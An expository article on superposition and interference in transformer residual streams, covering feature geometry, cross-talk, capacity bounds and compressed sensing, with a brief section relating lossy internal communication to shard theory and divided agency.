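# Superposition and interference as a limit on the information that parts of a neural network share

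## The shared channel inside a transformer, and the question about its losses

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It consists of many components that process a text in a fixed order and exchange information by adding vectors (lists of numbers) to one shared vector. Many researchers who study the insides of these networks think the shared vector holds far more separate pieces of information than it has numbers. If they are right, the pieces overlap, which is called superposition, and a component that picks out one piece also picks up traces of others, which are called interference or cross-talk. How much information is lost to interference bears on whether a trained network behaves as one agent or as a loose collection of parts.

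### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The model's width, m, is the number of entries in each vector. In pythia-1b, a small open model whose internals researchers often study, m is 2,048; the largest models have widths in the tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (16 in pythia-1b), each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position in the text to another's. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on one position at a time. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a nonlinear function to it.

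No component replaces the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on, so that the vector at any point in the stack is a running total:

x = e + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Here e is the vector the token started with, and each Δ is the output of one earlier component. This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it.

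"Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for matrix multiplication. To read, a component multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, which responds to some directions in the m-dimensional space and not others. To write, it multiplies its result by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. No direct connection runs from a particular head in layer 5 to a particular neuron in layer 9. The neuron receives the whole sum, in which the head's contribution is not labeled. The head's output affects the neuron only if the head writes along a direction to which the neuron's input weights respond. Multiplying the earlier component's write matrix by the later component's read matrix gives the strength of this effect, which Elhage and colleagues named a virtual weight. The model does not store this number, which follows from two sets of weights that training has adjusted separately.

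Even so, the directions in which components write and read can largely determine which of them communicate. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compares the stream to a wide radio band on which each component transmits and receives at its own frequencies. Wang used the weights alone to compute how closely every writer's directions match every later reader's in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70% and 89% of the pairs of heads, depending on the model, lay more than two standard deviations from what random orientation would produce. Some pairs matched closely, while others were nearer to perpendicular than chance would predict. In untrained models only 2–3% of pairs were that far from random in either direction, so training produces the sorting. The map shows which channels the weights permit, but not what passes through them on a given text.

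A vector that a component writes stays in the sum, but the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that every later component responds nonlinearly to the altered sum, and each also rescales the stream before using it. An extra vector at layer 10 therefore changes what layers 11, 12 and 13 write, and no simple rule predicts the total change at layer 20.

A component may also lack information because of the order of computation, rather than crowding. A head can read only what earlier layers have already written. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a head sometimes has to work out something that the model also works out at earlier tokens, because the model does so there only in later layers, where the head has no access to it. A wider stream would not remove this limit.

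### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents as a direction in the stream. Examples could include "the subject is plural" and "this text is in Spanish". The standard illustration comes from older work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction. On this view, the stream at any moment is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, and a component finds the strength of a feature by projecting the stream onto that feature's direction.

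A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If the network used only perpendicular directions, it could hold at most m features, and each projection would return only one feature's value. Nearly perpendicular directions are far more numerous, and their number grows exponentially with m. They are also easy to find, because two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/m, so in pythia-1b a typical pair overlaps by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

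Superposition means that a network uses this room to represent more features than it has dimensions. From here on, d is the number of features, so superposition occurs when d exceeds m, the number of dimensions. The drawback is that when one feature is active, a component reading another feature receives a signal as if that other feature were slightly active.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, despite the interference this causes. They trained very small networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. In one case, with five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when all the features were active most of the time. When each feature was rarely active,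 the network stored extra features at oblique angles, which caused some interference between them. Features that seldom occur together seldom disturb each other, so the number active at the same time, k, matters as much as the total number stored. A nonlinear step after the projection also helps because it can remove small false signals.

It has not been proven that large language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that methods for splitting the stream into sparse directions recover millions of interpretable features. This evidence is inconclusive because neurons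 can come to respond to several things even when there are enough neurons to represent each one separately, and the splitting methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Some properties also seem to occupy curved or multi-dimensional shapes rather than single directions. Everything that follows about interference assumes that superposition is a good approximation.

### One message, from subject to verb

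Grammatical number is a convenient test message. After "The keys to the cabinet", an English speaker expects "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A model that gets this right has to encode that "keys" is plural, carry that information to the end of the phrase, and use it there to choose the verb.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, 2024) traced this message through Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's verb preference changed. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. At the last position in the text, its output fell into two clusters along a single direction, one for singular subjects and one for plural.

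The MLP in the same layer runs just after this head, and one of its neurons, number 2069, has input weights that respond to that direction. When the subject is plural, the head's output raises the neuron's value, and the neuron writes a vector that favours "are" and "were". When the subject is singular, the value goes negative and the neuron favours "is", "has" and "was". Neurons in several later MLPs respond to the signal in a similar way.

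Ferrando and Costa-jussà checked that the direction carries the message by adding the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. This switched the model from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The model's other top predictions for the next word stayed mostly the same, so at least this message could change without visibly disturbing much else.

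*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), the newest account of the same task, measures how narrow the message is in pythia-1b. The researchers reduced the main route to one attention head and 18 neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the point where the model chooses the verb. The ten fire strongly for plural nouns but hardly more for singular nouns than for non-nouns, so they come closer to marking plurals than to encoding number in general. The head can send information along 256 dimensions. When the researchers replaced the value along one of these with its value from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the verb preference shifted 71% as far as changing the subject would have shifted it. Swapping the other 255 had almost no effect.

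Yao and colleagues do not claim that this route is the complete mechanism. A second head two layers later carries a weaker copy of the signal, and neurons at the preposition also carry some of it. These copies matter for any estimate of loss, because a signal degraded on one path may still arrive by another.

### The bandwidth argument of 2021

The plural signal takes up one direction out of 2,048, but many other signals also need space in the channel. Elhage and colleagues raised this concern in 2021 by comparing the number of neurons with the number of dimensions in the stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and whatever they pass on has to reach equally many neurons above. Pythia-1b is shallower, but its first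 eight layers still have 65,536 neurons for 2,048 dimensions, a ratio of 32 to 1.

Information also stays in the stream until some component removes it, so dimensions behave like memory as well as bandwidth. Elhage and colleagues concluded that bandwidth should be "in very high demand", and that the layers must somehow be communicating in superposition. They also saw hints that some components clear space by reading what others had written and writing its negative.

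This passage introduced the idea that the parts of a transformer compete for a channel too small for them. The argument is based on counting, with no measurement of how much information is lost. The paper's experiments could not test it because they used transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. The count also overstates the load to an unknown degree, since most neurons may be inactive on any given token and several may write similar information, as the ten plural-detecting neurons of pythia-1b do. The same paper mentions two facts that reduce the competition. A head reads and writes only a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces, and the token vectors mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream.

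Five years later, Wang describes the same channel as carrying millions of channels that are nearly free of interference. This describes how many nearly perpendicular directions exist. Like the 2021 count, it does not measure loss. Heavy demand and low interference are compatible if few features are active at a time. Interference is still a research problem, however. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard the virtual weights that exist only because features overlap as a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, beyond its behaviour on single examples.

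### Why the size of the loss might matter

A separate question is what sort of agent training produces. One familiar answer is a system that pursues a single goal everywhere. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed, gives another. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the theory describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that are learned from past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, when a person finds a friend's smile rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. The resulting shard pulls the person towards friends in similar situations later. The podcast AXRP (2023), in an episode with Pope, presents the theory as a view of AI alignment that stresses what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. On this view, a trained network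 would contain several shards, each strong in its own contexts and favouring its own outcomes. Shards need not be agents with their own models of the world, and the theory leaves open whether they stay distinct or settle over time into one consistent set of preferences.

Something would have to keep them distinct, and human organizations suggest a candidate. A company or a state also contains parts with their own concerns, and the centre holds them together imperfectly, partly because it receives only summaries of summaries of what the parts see. Economists call the cumulative effect control loss. When head office knows a division's situation only in outline, the division keeps some freedom to act on its own knowledge, even if it formally answers to head office.

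If the messages inside a network are also lossy, its parts might stay semi-autonomous for a similar reason. A learned influence could depend on details that the rest of the network receives only imprecisely, so the rest could neither correct it fully nor absorb it. If the loss is tiny, any lasting division between the parts needs another explanation, for example that training never rewarded the network for reconciling them. Nobody seems to have published the full argument from overlapping directions to divided agency, and it holds only if three separate questions are answered in its favour.

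One question is how much information the channel loses. The answer depends on how many features are active together, whether errors grow or shrink from layer to layer, and what measurements of trained models show.

Another question is whether interference is the same kind of loss as a manager's summary. A manager who summarizes chooses what to leave out and may have an interest in the choice. Interference leaves the message in the stream but adds traces of other messages, which a reader with the right weights may be able to filter out.

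The last question is whether this kind of loss produces autonomy at all. A garbled signal may only make a part do its job worse, without giving it a goal of its own. And a part can act independently even when it receives every signal perfectly, if training has given it a different criterion for what to do with them.

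## How one component reads another's message through interference

How much information the channel loses depends first on a single act of reading, in which a component picks one feature out of the running total. Let fᵢ be the strength of feature i on a given token, and let wᵢ be the direction along which the network writes it. The vector in the stream, h, is then a weighted sum:

h = Σⱼ fⱼwⱼ

A component reads feature i with a vector of its own weights, vᵢ. It multiplies vᵢ and h entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives their inner product, ⟨vᵢ, h⟩. Because h is a sum, the result splits into two parts:

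⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩fᵢ + Σ(j≠i) ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ

The first part is the signal, which equals the true strength fᵢ when ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩ is 1. The second part is the cross-talk. Every other feature contributes its strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the reader's direction vᵢ, so a feature contributes nothing if it is inactive or if its direction is perpendicular to vᵢ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, adds a third part for noise and anything else in the stream that the features do not account for.

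Suppose a neuron reads the feature "the subject is plural", and the feature "this text is in Spanish" overlaps the neuron's direction by 0.02. If the Spanish feature is active with strength 3, it adds 0.06 to the neuron's reading. The neuron then reads 1.06 for a plural subject of strength 1, and 0.06 instead of 0 for a singular subject. In English text, the Spanish feature is inactive, so the overlap adds nothing.

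The simplest reader uses the same direction for reading a feature as for writing it, so vᵢ = wᵢ. Researchers call this a tied readout, and its cross-talk depends only on the angles between features. A transformer has separate read and write matrices, so its readers need not be tied. Olah and colleagues treat the products ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ as virtual weights between features. In these terms, a cross-talk coefficient is a connection from feature j to feature i that may serve no function in the network.

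### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case of superposition, two features share one dimension, so h is a single number. Shi and colleagues analyze this case for features that are independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The network writes the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The readers use a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. One reader applies it to h to recover the first feature, and the other applies it to −h to recover the second.

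| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. When both features are on they cancel, and both readers return zero. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². A standard score, R², compares this error with the feature's variance, here p(1 − p). An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average. For the ReLU readers,

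R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

If each feature is on 1% of the time, R² is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear reader can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. If it returns 1 when h is 1 and 0 when h is 0, it must return −1 when h is −1, where the right answer is 0. Its best fit is h/2 + p, which has an R² of exactly 1/2 however rare the features are, because each feature contributes half of the variance of h. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a researcher who tests for a feature with a linear probe may get a low score even though the network itself can read the feature almost perfectly.

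The network could instead keep the first feature and drop the second. If the reader always returns 0 for the dropped feature, the total error is p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If the reader returns the dropped feature's average instead, the error is slightly lower, at p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below one third.

### Three features in a plane

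In two dimensions, three features can point in directions 120° apart, so each pair overlaps by −1/2. If strengths are never negative and only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the three tied readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the readers recover all three features exactly for any t.

Interference causes errors when several features are active at once. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength t, the reader for each gets t from its own feature and −t/2 from the other, so it measures half the true strength. The reader for feature 3 still correctly registers it as absent. If all three features are active with strength t, their directions add up to zero, so h is the zero vector and the stream is the same as when no feature is active.

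Both arrangements appeared in the 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which compressed a list of features x to h = Wx and rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of constants, or biases. Training penalized the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance I. When exactly one feature is active, with strength 1, the penalty summed over the features is

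Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ(i≠j) Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks when the network represents more features, and the second grows when those features interfere. Without the ReLU, the second sum counts every overlap, and the best network represents only as many features as it has dimensions. Adding the ReLU removes negative overlaps from the second sum as long as only one feature is active at a time, so the network can represent more features by having them share dimensions.

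Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions while varying how often the features were active. Over a wide range of frequencies, the networks used half a dimension per feature by placing features in opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional case. At other frequencies, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers suspected that some of this neat geometry was specific to the toy model.

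### How small the overlap can be

Every arrangement of more features than dimensions has some overlap, and a short argument gives the least possible amount. Take d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m, and list all their inner products in a d × d matrix. The diagonal entries are 1, so the matrix's eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions span at most m dimensions. The squares of m numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m(d/m)² = d²/m. This is also the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix. Subtracting the d diagonal entries leaves

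Σ(i≠j) ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ d(d − m)/m

*Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states the theorem that sets the minimum total squared overlap. Only a "tight frame", an arrangement that covers every direction of the space evenly, reaches this minimum. A regular pentagon in the plane is a tight frame, so its total squared overlap is exactly the minimum, 7.5.

The total covers d(d − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by that number gives a minimum for the average squared overlap, and the worst pair cannot lie below the average. This gives the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974:

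max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

*Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) derives the whole family of such bounds from dimensionality alone, so they hold regardless of training or data. If pythia-1b represents ten features per dimension, or 20,480 in all, some pair must overlap by at least 0.021. Random directions typically overlap by 0.022, so even a perfect arrangement would lower the average squared overlap by only about a tenth. With this many features, training can do little to reduce the total overlap, though it can affect which features overlap.

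The amount of cross-talk depends on which features are active. If all 20,480 features had strengths of about 1 with random signs, cross-talk in a tied readout would typically be three times the signal, even in the best arrangement. If only 20 were active, it would typically be about 0.09 times the signal.

Shi and colleagues caution that the error bounds assume linear readers, features that all vary equally and independently, and the goal of reconstructing every feature at one point in the network. The bounds therefore do not directly limit a nonlinear reader's error or the loss on a task. For example, a neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" needs one feature out of thousands, and only accurately enough to favour the right verb. Cross-talk of 0.09 on a signal of 1 would seldom reverse that choice unless the evidence were already close to balanced.

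### What lowers the cost in practice

Sparsity reduces interference errors most when the reader is nonlinear. In a linear readout, a single active feature creates false readings of others. In the two-feature case, the ReLU readers are wrong only when both features are active, so errors occur with probability p² instead of p. For features active on 1% of tokens, that is once in 10,000 tokens instead of once in 100.

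The ReLU removes only negative cross-talk. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind because it can create false activations that survive the ReLU. A negative bias also removes small positive values. A bias of −0.1 removes false signals of up to 0.1, but it also reduces a true signal of 1 to 0.9 and removes a true signal of 0.08 entirely. In the pentagon arrangement, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained made up for this shrinkage with longer feature vectors, which restore strong signals but not the faintest ones.

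In a transformer, MLP neurons can filter out cross-talk this way because they are nonlinear. An attention head selects nonlinearly which tokens to read from, but it copies information from them through linear maps, so any cross-talk it picks up stays in the message until a later component filters it out.

A network can also tune its readers separately from its writers. Shi and colleagues compare the best linear reader with a tied one, which reuses the writer's weights, for d features that vary equally and independently and are arranged in a tight frame in m dimensions. The best reader divides the error by d/m, or by ten when there are ten features per dimension. In that case, the error falls from nine times the features' variance to nine tenths of it, barely better than guessing the average. Most of this gain comes from shrinking the output. The best reader points in the same direction as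 the tied one but has only m/d of its length, so it shrinks the signal along with the interference. Separate tuning helps more when some features are active far more often than others, because the reader can then turn away from the features that would interfere most.

The last way to reduce interference is for features that never occur together to share a direction. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent four features in two dimensions, grouped in pairs whose members never occurred together. The networks placed the members of each pair in opposite directions. A ReLU can separate them, and the harmful case, in which both are active, never arises. Olah and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two sets of 100 features, where only one set was active at a time. Some overlaps between the sets were large and negative. The plural and singular signals in Gemma 2B, which form two clusters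 along one direction, could be such a pair, although a single feature with two values would look the same.

In the 2022 toy models, the networks placed features that often occur together at right angles if there was room. With two sets of ten such features and only ten dimensions, features in the same set barely overlapped, and nearly all the interference was between the sets. With less room, the networks placed correlated features side by side, and with even less, they merged them. Merging two features leaves only their sum in the residual stream, so a later component can detect that at least one is present but not which was stronger.

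### When interference helps

All of these devices avoid or suppress cross-talk. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that a network can also use cross-talk when its features are correlated. They trained the same kind of small network on Wikipedia text instead of artificial features. Each of about 1.6 million training samples listed which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the network had to compress and then rebuild that list.

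Some words tend to appear together, so the presence of one is evidence for the others. "December" and "Christmas" often share a passage, and the trained network gave them overlapping directions. When both words were present, interference from "December" raised the reading of "Christmas" towards its correct value. When all twelve months occurred, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a passage that listed the months did not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

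The mathematics is simplest for a linear network with tied readers. Suppose the d features vary together so closely that the data have at most m independent ways of varying. The best network then recovers every feature exactly, and the cross-talk on feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

The cross-talk is proportional to the signal. If a feature's direction has a squared length of 0.3, the feature supplies 30% of its own reading and the features active with it supply the other 70%. The squared lengths of these short directions add up to m. When a network relies on a ReLU to filter cross-talk, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the shorter directions. Prieto and colleagues saw clusters of related words when they compressed the list to 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions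 and came back when they added weight decay.

Real text only roughly satisfies the condition, and the networks combined both methods. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. When the researchers presented one of these words alone, the network recovered almost nothing of it (R² near zero). In ordinary passages the R² was above 0.5, and in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words helped the network recover it. The same surrounding words also occur in passages without "Beatles", where a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear reader was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

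These results come from networks that rebuild word lists through tied readers. Language models contain similar clusters and also arrange the months in a circle, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. If the account does apply to language models, a component's reading of a feature depends partly on the presence of other features that usually occur with it. Prieto and colleagues note that cross-talk matches the signal less well when a sample's correlations differ from those of the training data. The reading would then be least reliable for unusual combinations, such as a passage that mentions the Beatles in an unfamiliar setting. The average error could still be small, with the largest errors in these exceptional details.

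### What a better reader can remove, and what no reader can

Unlike random noise, cross-talk is determined by which other features are active, so the same text run through the same network produces the same cross-talk each time. The overlaps between features depend partly on chance during training. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starting points, the useful weights agreed but the interference weights were unrelated. The overlaps stay fixed after training, so a component that takes the other active features into account can subtract the cross-talk.

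When features 1 and 2 of the three features in a plane are active with strength t and feature 3 is off, separate ReLU readers return t/2 for each active feature. A reader that computes all three inner products can recover the correct strengths by subtracting the smallest product from each and multiplying the results by 2/3. The inner products here are t/2, t/2 and −t, so this reader returns t, t and 0. The same method works whenever at least one of the three features is off.

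Engineers developed such readers for mobile telephony. In code-division multiple access (CDMA), many users transmit at once on a shared band, each with a signature waveform, and overlapping signatures interfere. *Reduced-Dimension Multiuser Detection* (2011) describes several receivers. The simplest uses only one signature, so it also picks up the other users, much as a tied reader does. A decision-feedback receiver decodes the strongest users first and subtracts their signals, which makes the weak ones easier to detect. A decorrelating receiver uses the known overlaps between all the signatures to cancel the interference completely. However, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) notes that this amplifies any real noise.

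Linear readers can cancel all interference between features only if the features' directions are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. In m dimensions, a linear reader that still detects its own feature can be perpendicular to at most m − 1 independent directions. Sparsity and nonlinear steps have to limit the remaining interference. A single neuron, which computes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function, cannot do most of the subtractions needed to remove interference by itself. A whole layer can do more, and later layers may correct some of the errors from earlier ones.

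A component can fully recover a message only if different patterns of active features produce different vectors. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a sufficient condition for this. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states that if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, each signal with at most s nonzero values produces a different vector. If two such signals produced the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Finding the right signal can still be hard because searching directly for the sparsest match is intractable in general, although practical approximations exist.

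Any two of the three directions in the plane are independent, so the condition covers patterns with one active feature but not patterns with two. If strengths could be negative, features 1 and 2 at strength t would produce the same vector as feature 3 at strength −t. Forbidding negative strengths removes this collision, but all three features at equal strength still produce the same vector as no active features. When two patterns produce the same vector, no reader, however large or well trained, can tell from it which one occurred.

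## How many features can be read at the same time

The residual stream limits both d, the number of features stored, and k, the number active at the same time. The limit on k is the important one, because the limit on d is so loose that it hardly matters.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how loose the limit on d is by using directions whose entries are randomly +1/√m or −1/√m. Two such directions have a chance of at most 2exp(−mμ²/2) of overlapping by more than μ, positively or negatively. A set of d directions has about d²/2 pairs, so if d is smaller than exp(mμ²/4), the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below 1, and a set with no such pair must exist. With m = 4,096 and μ = 0.2, this guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions, and doubling the width m squares that number.

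With many features active, however, even small overlaps can add up to a large error.

### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose the stream has m = 4,096 dimensions and d = 1,000,000 features, whose directions are random and have length 1. Every active feature has strength 1. Each reader uses its feature's direction and counts the feature as present if the reading exceeds 0.5. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a trained model.

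When k features are active, the cross-talk on a reader is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(k/m). Cross-talk above 0.5 causes a false reading when the feature is inactive, and cross-talk of −0.5 or less causes a miss by pulling a true signal below the threshold. The ratio of signal power to interference power is the squared signal divided by the average squared cross-talk, and it equals m/k here.

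| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Signal-to-interference power | Expected false readings | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 164 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 82 | 3 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 41 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 20 | 12,000 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 10 | 55,000 | 22 |

When k rises from 50 to 400, the threshold falls from 4.5 to 1.6 standard deviations of cross-talk, and the number of false readings rises from 3 to 55,000. Only about 380 of the readings above the threshold would then be real features. Raising the threshold to 1 would cut the false readings to about 690, but the readers would miss half of the active features.

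The number of stored features matters far less. With ten million features, k has to drop from 50 to 41 to keep the readers at 3 false readings. With a billion, it has to drop to 30.

The figure of 55,000 false readings also assumes that something reads all million features. An MLP layer in a stream of this width would typically have 16,384 neurons. If each neuron read one feature, the layer would make about one false reading every 20 tokens at k = 50, and about 900 per token at k = 400.

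Real components also rescale the stream before they read it. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that RMSNorm, a common form of rescaling, gives every vector the same length. It shrinks signal and cross-talk by the same factor, which preserves their ratio, but it does not shrink a neuron's bias, which sets the neuron's threshold. Suppose the bias suits vectors with 50 active features. At k = 400, rescaling leaves the cross-talk as large as it was at k = 50 but shrinks each true signal to about 35% of its size at k = 50. The million readers would still make only about 3 false readings, but they would miss about 90% of the active features. When many features are active, information may therefore be lost mainly because neurons fail to respond.

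### What one weighted sum can guarantee

The readers in the example do well on typical sets of 50 features but fail on some. Among a million random directions, a few overlap each reader's own direction by about 0.07. If eight of the features with the largest positive overlaps are active together, their cross-talk exceeds 0.5. A random draw of 50 features would almost never include all eight, but a guarantee for every possible set has to cover that case.

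Garg and colleagues study this stricter requirement, under which each reader must recover its feature to within ε for every pattern of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. One way to ensure this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that k active features together add an error of at most ε. The width needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted overlap, so this construction needs a width of order k² log d. With k = 50 and ε = 0.5, overlaps must stay below 0.01, and random directions need about 550,000 dimensions, compared with the million needed to give every feature its own perpendicular direction.

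A better choice of directions cannot improve much on this. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k), even if training can choose the reading weights independently of the writing directions. Their proof considers the table of overlaps between every reader and every writing direction, whose rank is at most the stream's width, m. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large subset of features therefore contains a pair with a large overlap. A counting argument then shows that some reader has large overlaps with at least 2k features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together. The bound does not specify its constants, so it gives no exact minimum width for the example.

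This result concerns the overlaps between reading and writing directions, which can't be determined from the angles among the writing directions alone. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the writing directions are nearly parallel, all the reading directions are nearly parallel, and each feature's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to its writing direction. Every feature can still be recovered, at a width of the same order. The construction requires long vectors, so limits on vector length rule it out. Without such limits, measuring only the writing directions does not show how many features the network can read.

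Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the result. Garg and colleagues prove the same nearly quadratic bound for readers that only have to decide whether a feature is on or off. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates the patterns that contain a feature from those that don't, the weighted sum must have separated them already. For example, when two features share one dimension and only one is active, the weighted sum for a feature is already higher when that feature is present than when it is absent, and the ReLU only corrects the values.

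### Typical patterns and joint decoding

The requirement becomes much weaker if the readers only have to succeed on a pattern that is unrelated to the directions. Vompa derives a sufficient width for random directions, which without other noise is approximately

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

Here δ is the permitted chance that any reader errs by ε or more. With 50 active features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 7,600 dimensions, compared with 550,000 for the guarantee that covers every pattern. The required width grows in proportion to k instead of k². In simulations with 512 to 4,096 features and up to 24 active, Vompa found that the normal approximation used in the worked example predicts failure rates well when failures are rare.

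In a trained network, the directions and the patterns are related, so the width formula may overestimate the width needed for familiar combinations of features and underestimate it for unusual ones.

Sparse optimization can recover every pattern of k features with a width roughly proportional to k. It searches for the list of feature strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed vector, instead of giving each feature a separate reader. If the feature directions meet a certain condition, which random directions do when there are enough dimensions, recovery is exact at a width of order k log(d/k), where d is the total number of features. For a million features, k ln(d/k) is about 500 at k = 50 and 3,100 at k = 400. The required width is these figures multiplied by an unspecified constant, so they don't show whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for 400 features. The search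 does better than separate readers because it can attribute cross-talk to the features that caused it.

### Which decoder a transformer component resembles

Garg and colleagues study readers with a bias and a ReLU, which resemble MLP neurons. The linear copying in an attention head separates features no better than these readers do. The neurons in a layer work in parallel, so none can use another's result. Their combined output is more flexible than a single neuron's, because the layer writes a weighted sum of many nonlinear responses. Garg and colleagues leave open how much such a decoder can recover.

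Elhage and colleagues noted a similar gap between their toy networks and compressed sensing. Their networks decode with one linear map and one nonlinearity, so they are less powerful than the algorithms compressed sensing allows. A width too small for those algorithms is therefore also too small for the toy networks.

Several layers in sequence could come closer to sparse optimization. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement a decoder that refines its estimate in repeated steps, and infers that language models may store features too densely to be read in a single step. Vompa also tested step-by-step decoding on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, by replacing the vectors at layer 18 with reconstructions from at most 32 features. A single-step method raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. Finding the strongest feature, subtracting it and repeating this 32 times raised the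 loss by only 0.041. A different iterative method raised it by 0.132 after 16 rounds, so repetition does not always help. The 0.041 result came from an algorithm run outside the model, and Vompa calls the connection to what language models do speculative.

Each refinement also requires more layers, so a neuron in an early layer can use only a single reading of the vector, even if a long chain of later layers might recover more from it.

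### How many bits one vector holds

In the example, the readers reach their limit before the vector runs out of bits. If each of the 4,096 coordinates takes 16 bits, the vector can hold at most 65,536 bits. The count has to assume limited precision because, as Shi and colleagues note, even a few coordinates with unlimited precision could distinguish any number of messages. Naming which 50 of a million features are active takes about 780 bits, and naming 400 takes about 5,100. That is less than a tenth of the vector's maximum, but the readers fail at 400 features because each takes only one weighted sum.

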